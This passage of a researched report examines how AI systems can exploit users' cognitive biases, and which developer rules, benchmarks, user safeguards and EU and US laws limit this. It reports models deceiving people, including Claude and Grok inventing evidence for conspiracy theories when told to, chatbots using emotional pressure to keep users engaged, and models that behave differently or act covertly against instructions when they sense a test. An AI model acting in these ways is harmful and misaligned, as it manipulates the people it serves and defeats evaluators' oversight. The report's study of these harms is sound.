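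Manipulation that somebody wrote down would probably be discovered. Profound says it extracted Muse's instructions less than three weeks after the launch, and a line telling the agent to frighten anxious customers would have made headlines. Former employees and court cases can also expose written plans. Targeting that an algorithm has learned from clicks and purchases is much less likely to be discovered, because no document describes it and each user sees only her own screen. The lack of evidence is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that large AI companies are instructing their assistants to exploit people's biases, but only a weak reason to doubt that their ranking and advertising systems have learned to do so.

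## Safeguards in models, products and users, and how well they work

Outsiders can rarely see what a company's ranking or advertising system has learned, so companies or users themselves have to provide much of the protection against manipulation. Developers write rules for their models and test whether the models follow them. Researchers have tried using labels, short videos, games and waiting periods to make people harder to manipulate. Several of these safeguards work in experiments, but few would have helped the phone shopper with the ticked $25 box.

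### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company's models should behave, sets out red-line principles that rule out using the models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. OpenAI kept these principles when it reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the five, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

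*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that applies to the phone shopper. Under this passage, a model that predicts a user will regret a choice can point out what she has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. So an assistant that detects how little data the shopper uses should tell her, rather than select the $15 plan without telling her.

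In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits never to use system prompts in ChatGPT to deliberately make answers less objective. It says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for extra time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a rule added in October 2025 discourages language that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant, and neither businesses nor users can switch it off. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's replies. The company presented this as an improvement in tone, but in the experiment on companion apps, hinting that there was more to say was the tactic that kept people longest.

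OpenAI's promise about system prompts covers only its own products. A business that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps such changes transparent, but customers who use the assistant never see the business's system prompt.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about methods. Claude may change people's beliefs with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Businesses can't lift the ban on manipulating users against their own interests, for instance with false urgency. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone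 in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Like definitions of manipulation as hidden influence, this test doesn't cover a chatbot that openly pleads with a user to stay. Only the separate rule against exploiting emotions covers that case.

All three companies also restrict their customers through usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and Google forbids fraud, scams and other deceptive uses. A company can enforce such a policy only if it notices the abuse, which is hard when the assistant's replies are accurate and the deception is in the page around them.

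### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Google DeepMind has also set a threshold for concern about models' ability to manipulate people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the threshold as exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tests for this on human participants, using Akbulut and colleagues' methods, and reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Because the threshold requires severe harm, a model that persuaded a million people to buy slightly overpriced phone plans might never reach it.

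In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

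Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on the list of risks it was still researching, and that other companies' frameworks had never included it. Google has since added a threshold for it.

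OpenAI's criteria suit bioweapons better than the exploitation of cognitive biases. The shopper's loss of $10 a month is neither instantaneous nor irreversible, and the same is true for everyone else who accepts the ticked box. Such harms could arguably be handled with everyday rules instead of a test for catastrophes. But the framework required OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model was before releasing it, and a rule in the Model Spec doesn't require that. OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models follow the Spec and admits that they don't yet follow it fully, partly because training can teach behaviour that contradicts it.

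### Counting manipulative tactics

Outside researchers test models with benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products.
- **User retention:** fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is.
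- **Sycophancy:** being slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views.
- **Anthropomorphisation:** claiming to be a person or to have a person's feelings.
- **Harmful generation:** producing misinformation or advice on crime.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it.

Each of 14 models answered every prompt once. Three of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged whether each answer, including their own, contained the dark pattern. On average, 48% of the answers did. Sneaking was the most common pattern (79%) and sycophancy the least common (13%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest at 61%. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the chatbots people use now.

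The overall rate also depends on which behaviors it counts. It includes harmful generation, such as helping a user write misinformation, which is harmful but doesn't manipulate that user. GPT-4o scored 55% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48%, but both scored 50% when harmful generation was excluded.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in four-turn conversations across 1,000 scenarios, including shopping, emotional support and life planning. Each model got a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote private reasoning before every reply. GPT-4o played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o read the reasoning and the replies and scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

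Four of the 13 models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four are highly capable, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored significantly lower. No model flatly denied facts the user had described or stuck to a claim after the user had shown it was wrong. Flattery and feigned neutrality were more common.

Yue and colleagues then gave two of the models extra instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points and its score for making the user dependent fell by 1.41. When they told it to push for a particular outcome, both scores rose. Neither instruction changed how much the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. This suggests that protective system prompts help most with models that are also easiest to make manipulative.

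### Why a tactic count is not a measure of harm

In CogManip, simulated users resisted less when the model had a higher manipulation score, with a correlation of −0.89. Much of this correlation comes from the study's design, so it isn't strong evidence that the tactics work. The researchers told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI touched on a weakness. The same AI judge gave both scores in one pass, so if it rated a conversation as manipulative, it probably also rated the user as less resistant. The correlation also uses 65 averages, which leave out most of the variation between individual conversations.

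The judge's instructions also primed it to find manipulation, by discouraging scores of zero and listing one extra empathetic sentence as a possible tactic. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of people who rated 1,680 of the conversations (0.46, after adjusting for how harshly each person scored). One of the three most common tactics was hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality, and simulated users resisted *more* in conversations where the judge flagged it. Some of those models may really have been neutral.

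Experiments with people also suggest that the frequency of manipulative cues can be a poor measure of their effect. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, telling a model to use such cues more than tripled their frequency in political conversations but changed few additional minds. An assistant can also influence people without manipulative language. The ticked box contains no words, so a benchmark based on transcripts would give the phone company's assistant a perfect score.

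Another problem with benchmarks is that a model may work out that it is being tested, and this gets worse as models improve. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the same year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that this awareness can affect behavior. When they edited a model's reasoning so that it no longer mentioned a test, the model took more covert actions against its instructions.

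A low score on a manipulation test may mean only that the model behaves well when it detects a test. A high score can mislead too, because a model that detects a role-play might use tactics it wouldn't use on a real person. CogManip also gives the model a "hidden KPI" (a performance target) and a list of the user's weaknesses, which few real businesses would spell out. Logs of ordinary conversations would be better evidence, but only the companies running these systems have them.

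### Requiring the truth

A developer can require a model to be accurate instead of listing forbidden tactics. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this approach with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for or against it, and then rated their belief again. Fact-checks classified about 90% of the theories as false.

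The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, which raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second used ordinary GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either experiment, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. However, arguments against the theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

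In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. It remained about as good at talking people out of a theory, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as it had been told to, often because it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as it had been without the instruction. By these figures, weaker arguments explain a little over half of the drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory explain the rest.

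The remaining 4.6 points come mostly from true statements. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of truthful statements to mislead. The insurance assistant did this when it correctly said that burglaries had doubled. Checking claims one by one can't catch paltering, because each claim is true. Catching it would require judging what the user would conclude if she also knew what the model had left out, which is much harder to automate.

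In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four of the best models available in early 2026. They left the models' own safeguards in place but explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
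| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, which shows that a developer can build this safeguard into a model. Claude followed its instructions almost every time, although Anthropic's constitution forbids it to deceive or manipulate users, so a published rule is a poor guide to what a model will do when a business tells it to mislead people. Claude also had the largest effect, even though the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini. An instruction to be accurate in the system prompt is also a limited safeguard, because a business that wants to mislead its customers won't include one.

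Users' reactions won't reveal the problem either. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory thought the AI's arguments were better and its manner more collaborative than people who heard the case against, and their trust in AI rose more. Users were more careful about what they told others, however. In the fourth experiment, which asked about hypothetical posts, arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it had at most a small effect in the other direction.

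### Correcting the record

After the first experiment, a second chatbot told the misled participants what had happened and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction in the second experiment also left people less convinced than they were at the start. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

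The correction took place under ideal conditions. It came within minutes and covered everything the model had made up, and participants learned that the AI had deceived them on purpose. Costello and colleagues didn't check whether the effect lasted. Outside an experiment, someone would have to discover the deception and then reach the people affected, and only the company that deceived them would have a list of who they are.

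### Saying who is speaking, and why

Labels are the easiest safeguard to provide for users, but they do very little to stop AI-written messages from changing opinions. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about the writer. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than 90% of people believed them. Telling people that advice came from an AI didn't protect them from a flattering chatbot either.

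Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot call over 6,000 customers of a Chinese financial company to offer them loans. When it introduced itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were rejecting the chatbot rather than assessing the loan, so the disclosure would have put them off a good loan as easily as a bad one. The effect may be much smaller today, because people in 2019 had little practice talking to capable chatbots.

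Disclosing an adviser's motive can backfire, even though it tells people which way to correct. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close and earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, suggesting about $24 on average, compared with about $20 when they kept it secret. The guessers who were told discounted the advice too little, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who weren't told. A chatbot trained to increase sales could also exaggerate more after disclosure, without intending to, because training would favour whatever pitch works on customers who have read the disclosure.

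Knowing the source's motives helped more in the 1980 experiment, where people largely rejected misleading details from a driver's lawyer. They had seen the accident themselves, whereas the guessers had barely seen the jar. A label saying "this assistant earns a commission" should therefore help most with products the shopper already knows well.

People can also learn to spot messages aimed at their own weak points. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) had 828 people judge whether advertisements were targeted at their personality. Filling in a short questionnaire about the relevant trait beforehand made them up to 26 percentage points more accurate, but just reading a description of the trait didn't help. The test came immediately afterwards, and it is unknown how long the skill lasts or whether it changes what people buy.

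### Prebunking

Prebunking, also called psychological inoculation, means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative technique before they encounter real manipulation. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating, false dilemmas and emotional language. They ran two as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, asked viewers to identify the technique in a headline. Among about 22,600 people, those who had seen a video did about 5% better than those who hadn't.

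The benefit fades with time. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded sooner. A reminder made the effects last longer, apparently because people forget the lesson before they stop believing it.

Some results are less encouraging. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players had become more inclined to call everything false, but no better at telling true news from false. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) found that an inoculation video improved people's judgment of real headlines only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

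These trials used headlines and posts, so it's uncertain how well prebunking works in conversation. The videos teach people to notice emotional language and false choices, but AI models have changed opinions mostly by presenting many plausible facts. A viewer who had learned every technique in Roozenbeek's videos could still be misled by a calm list of true but selective claims.

### Training people out of a bias

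Carey Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce the biases themselves in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Participants either watched a half-hour video that explained several biases or played a computer game in which they made biased decisions, got personal feedback and practised. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and another covered anchoring, representativeness and the tendency to assume that other people think as we do.

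Each game reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times. These are large and lasting effects for a single session. But the tests used questions much like those in the training, and people taking a test of judgment know it may contain traps.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed that cue. They gave business students the training either before or after an unrelated class exercise, in which students made a decision about a car race modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already done the training were 19% less likely to choose the answer that confirmed their first impression. Who trained first depended on the course timetable, which is weaker than random assignment but hard for students to influence. This is the best sign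 that debiasing works outside a test. Johan Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found only a dozen studies of whether the effects of such training last, just one of which tested it in a new setting. They judged the evidence for real-life benefits insufficient.

No one seems to have tested whether this training protects people from an AI system trying to exploit a bias. It may not, because the students faced a problem that didn't change in response to them, while a company that tests its layouts would soon find out which tactics still work on trained customers.

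### Time to reconsider

A pause should weaken tactics that depend on hurry, including false deadlines and many defaults. Whether the pause comes before or after a person commits also matters.

A compulsory wait before a purchase can have large effects. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared American states before and after they introduced waiting periods for handguns, which usually last a few days, and estimated that these cut gun homicides by about 17%. Impulsive violence is very different from choosing a phone plan, but the estimate is at least based on what people did. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz (2015) tested a 24-hour pause on people who had received an unfair offer in a bargaining game. The pause made them less likely to reject the offer out of anger when they stood to win a large lottery prize, but had no effect when the stakes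 were a small amount of cash.

A right to cancel afterwards is much less effective. American law has long given customers three days to back out of most door-to-door sales. In a survey by the law professor Jeff Sovern (2014), sellers who had to offer such a right reported that customers hardly ever used it. Some customers were no doubt happy with their purchase, but present bias probably made others put off cancelling. The shopper would have to doubt her $25 plan within three days, before her first bill, and nothing would prompt her to. A message after a month comparing the data she used with the data she paid for would give her the reason for doubt that she lacked when she pressed "confirm".

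### Where each safeguard fails

| Safeguard | Bias or tactic it addresses | Strength of evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' rules for models | False urgency, guilt, flattery, hidden agendas | Weak: models differ greatly in whether they follow them | Training doesn't instil the rule, or the trick is outside the chat |
| Manipulation benchmarks | Tactics visible in a transcript | Fair for comparing models, poor for predicting harm | The model suspects a test, or the tactic has no effect on people |
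| Accuracy instruction | Invented evidence | Good: cut the harmful effect by about 60% in one large experiment | Selective true statements; a dishonest business leaves it out |
| Immediate correction | False beliefs | Good within minutes, untested later | Nobody notices the deception or can reach the people misled |
| "Written by AI" label | Mistaking a machine for a person | None for opinions; one large effect on sales | People believe the label and are persuaded anyway |
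| Disclosure of a motive | One-sided advice | Mixed, sometimes harmful | The adviser exaggerates more, and people discount too little |
| Prebunking | Emotional language, false choices, scapegoating | Small effects, lasting up to a month | Makes people doubt true claims too; misses calm, factual persuasion |
| Debiasing training | Anchoring, confirmation bias, representativeness | Good on tests for two months, thin elsewhere | People don't recognise the bias in a new setting |
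| Wait before buying | Urgency, defaults, present bias | Moderate, from other fields | The buyer doesn't use the time to think again |
| Right to cancel | Urgency, present bias | Weak: few people use it | People put off cancelling |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Anchoring on an AI's suggestion | Fairly good | Slow, and users dislike it |
| Audits of rewards and explanations | Steering that an algorithm has learned | Proposed, hardly tested | Needs records that only the company holds |

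## What the law prohibits

A business that wants to mislead its customers won't adopt safeguards voluntarily, but it still has to obey the law. Both the European Union (EU) and the United States forbid sellers from falsely claiming that a product is scarce, whether a person or a chatbot makes the claim. Their laws are less clear about influence that exploits a bias without lying, such as the pre-ticked $25 box, and they differ on how much harm it must do to be illegal.

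### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain AI practices since 2 February 2025. One of them, in Article 5(1)(a), is harmful manipulation. A company breaks this rule only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. It puts an AI system on the market, supplies it for use or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
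4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Subliminal techniques try to influence people without their awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. The Commission's first draft of the Act banned only these techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The addition matters because hidden cues, such as social priming and altered pixels, have had little or no effect on people in experiments.

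Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques are a broader group, which the European Commission describes as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. A technique that the target notices but can't resist can still qualify, so the ban could cover a companion app that openly pleads with a user to stay.

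The ban doesn't require intent either. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to manipulate because the people giving feedback during its training rate manipulative outputs highly. A provider can still defend itself by showing that the manipulation was incidental and that it took suitable precautions.

The third condition, a substantial effect on behaviour, is harder to apply to biases because a regulator normally asks how an average member of the affected group would react. If a tactic raises the share of customers who buy a plan from 30% to 36%, it changes the decisions of about 6 people in 100, and it is hard to argue that it impaired the average customer's judgment. The Commission borrows this test from consumer law, which doesn't require a fixed percentage of people to fall for a tactic. The Commission also lets regulators consider a particular person when a system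 tailors its manipulation to her.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. But the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be "material and significant", so it is unclear whether small losses to many people would qualify.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cites these high fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under the Act. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but they did not change the rules on manipulation.

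Ordinary persuasion remains legal. An AI system may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims and gives accurate, relevant information. The Commission contrasts this with software that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Even hidden influence can be legal if it does little harm, such as when a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

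### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses people have because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. This ban also applies only where there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that members of these groups may already find it harder to make such decisions. Its examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and an algorithm that targets people in poor districts with ruinous loans.

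The list of groups is closed. Debt and temporary unemployment can count as economic situations, but loneliness isn't covered, because anyone may experience it. A habit of accepting defaults isn't covered either, however reliably a company can detect it. A system that inferred each customer's biases and exploited them would therefore usually fall under the general ban, which has an extra condition, or under neither ban.

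### Consumer law and platform law

For most sales tactics, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) matters more than the AI Act. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It doesn't require significant harm or proof that anyone was misled. Article 6 covers false information about a product's availability, and an annex bans some practices in all circumstances, including false claims that an offer will end very soon.

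The directive describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, which could have excluded most biases. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that such a consumer can still have cognitive biases that impair her decisions. The case concerned an Italian lender that offered customers a loan and unrelated insurance at the same time. The court didn't treat this as aggressive in itself, even if the framing might make people think they had to take both. A regulator therefore has to show how the framing affects consumers in the particular case.

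Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X sold blue "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was buying them. Article 25 doesn't apply to a company's own online shop, which isn't a platform, or to practices that the consumer directive or data protection law covers.

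The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of AI models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and keep them at an acceptable level. Harmful manipulation covers strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, especially in long conversations where people can't detect the influence. The code doesn't forbid a phone company to use an approved model manipulatively. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

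### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. If they adopt it, its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

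Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this would close the gap that the Digital Services Act left for companies that aren't platforms. The proposal would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could add to the list without a new law. In some cross-border cases, it could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

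Two smaller changes would affect chatbots. The proposal states that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). That would help a regulator challenge a companion app that replies manipulatively when a user says goodbye, even if the user paid nothing extra. The proposal also treats a consumer as vulnerable if a misfortune or circumstance is grave enough to impair her judgment. This could include bereavement or severe loneliness, which the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities leaves out.

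The proposal also covers AI agents that make contracts for consumers. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš, 2026), a Czech news report, explains that consumers would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only some kinds or none. The rules would apply even if a consumer approved every purchase, as users of Meta's Muse do. Agents would also have to disclose certain information, so that they don't become "double agents" that secretly serve sellers. Sibony and colleagues think more study is needed on whether the rules would adequately protect people who use such agents.

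The Commission left out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, the measure closest to a ban on exploiting personal biases. Its impact assessment had favoured the ban, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such rule in the article on advertising. That article covers only minors and sensitive personal data, such as data on health or religion.

BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supports the proposal on behalf of European consumer groups. Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies argued during the public consultation that existing law already deals with these harms. The companies have a point about false scarcity, which is already illegal, but they are less convincing about defaults, because the 2005 directive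 doesn't mention them and regulators have to argue each case.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no federal law against manipulation by AI. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce.

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and each term has its own test. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that affects their choices. Intent is not required. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

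Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980), a small harm to many people can count as substantial. According to the statement, the FTC usually targets sellers who create or take advantage of an obstacle to consumers' free choice. Courts haven't settled whether a cognitive bias is such an obstacle.

The best-known dark-pattern cases mostly involve people who paid for something without meaning to. Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million because confusing buttons let players buy items by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made cancelling difficult. Of this, $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each on average.

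The Amazon case relied heavily on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (2010). For subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels, sellers must state the terms clearly, get express informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Companies that knowingly break this law face fines. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of winning refunds in such cases.

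A company's own experiments can be evidence of exploitation, as a smaller case shows. Credit Karma, a financial website, told people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards, but for many offers almost a third of applicants were turned down. Its experiments had shown that people clicked on "pre-approved" more often than on a claim of excellent odds, which helped the company choose its wording. The FTC used those experiments to help build its case, and in 2022 Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

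In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to CBS and ABC reports relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). By mid-October, the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connects the subpoenas with safety incidents, and nothing public suggests that the FTC is investigating whether AI companies exploit cognitive biases.

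In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm to children. The FTC uses such orders for research, and they may not lead to a case.

### Rules for companion chatbots

American states have gone further than Congress on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules with extra protection for minors, and lets people who are harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version also banned unpredictable rewards that keep people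 chatting, but legislators removed the ban. These laws mostly require disclosure, which did little in experiments to protect people from AI persuasion.

Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, such as pretending to feel lonely or abandoned when a child wants to end a conversation. Researchers found some replies of this kind in companion apps. The law does not extend this protection to adults.

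China addresses manipulation of adults too. Its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025, and final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft forbade emotional manipulation and the use of "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It also required companion services to let users leave easily. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft didn't generally require significant harm. But "unreasonable decisions" is vague, which gives the regulator a lot of discretion.

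### One shopping assistant under both systems

Suppose the box for the $25 plan is already ticked, and the phone company's assistant tells the shopper that only four places remain on that plan, although the company has set no limit. She takes the plan and pays $120 a year more than she needs to. If a million customers see the same thing and the tactics persuade an extra 6% of them, 60,000 people together overpay by $7.2 million a year.

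The invented shortage is easy to classify because it is a false statement about availability. It breaks the EU's consumer directive if it is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. In the United States it is deceptive because a claim of scarcity is meant to affect the decision to buy. A company is responsible for what its assistant tells customers, even if nobody told the assistant to say it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes.

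Investigators still have to find a suspect claim, which is difficult because an assistant can tell one customer about a shortage and say nothing to the next, and only the company has all the transcripts. Once they find it, European authorities can require the company to prove it, and can treat it as false if the proof is inadequate. The FTC can demand stock records and test results.

The ticked box is a harder case because the price beside it is accurate. EU law already entitles customers to a refund of extra payments obtained through a pre-ticked box, but that rule covers add-ons such as insurance, and the $25 plan is the main product. The same distinction could keep the box off the proposed list of banned dark patterns, which would leave only the general ban on manipulative interfaces. Under current law, a regulator would have to show that the box is likely to change the average consumer's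 decision and falls short of the care a professional seller owes customers.

In the United States, the box is deceptive only if the page as a whole misleads people about what they are buying. Under the unfairness test, the $7.2 million loss is probably a substantial injury, and the box offers customers no obvious benefit. But the company would argue that customers could have avoided the loss by choosing the other plan. If the plan renews automatically, the FTC could also argue that a ticked box isn't express informed consent. The company would reply that the customer saw the price and pressed "confirm".

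| Rule | Invented shortage | Ticked $25 box | Hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Deceptive, but probably too little harm | Covered only if an AI system sets the tick, and probably too little harm | Significant harm to individuals |
| EU consumer directive | Illegal | Uncertain | That the box changes the average consumer's decision |
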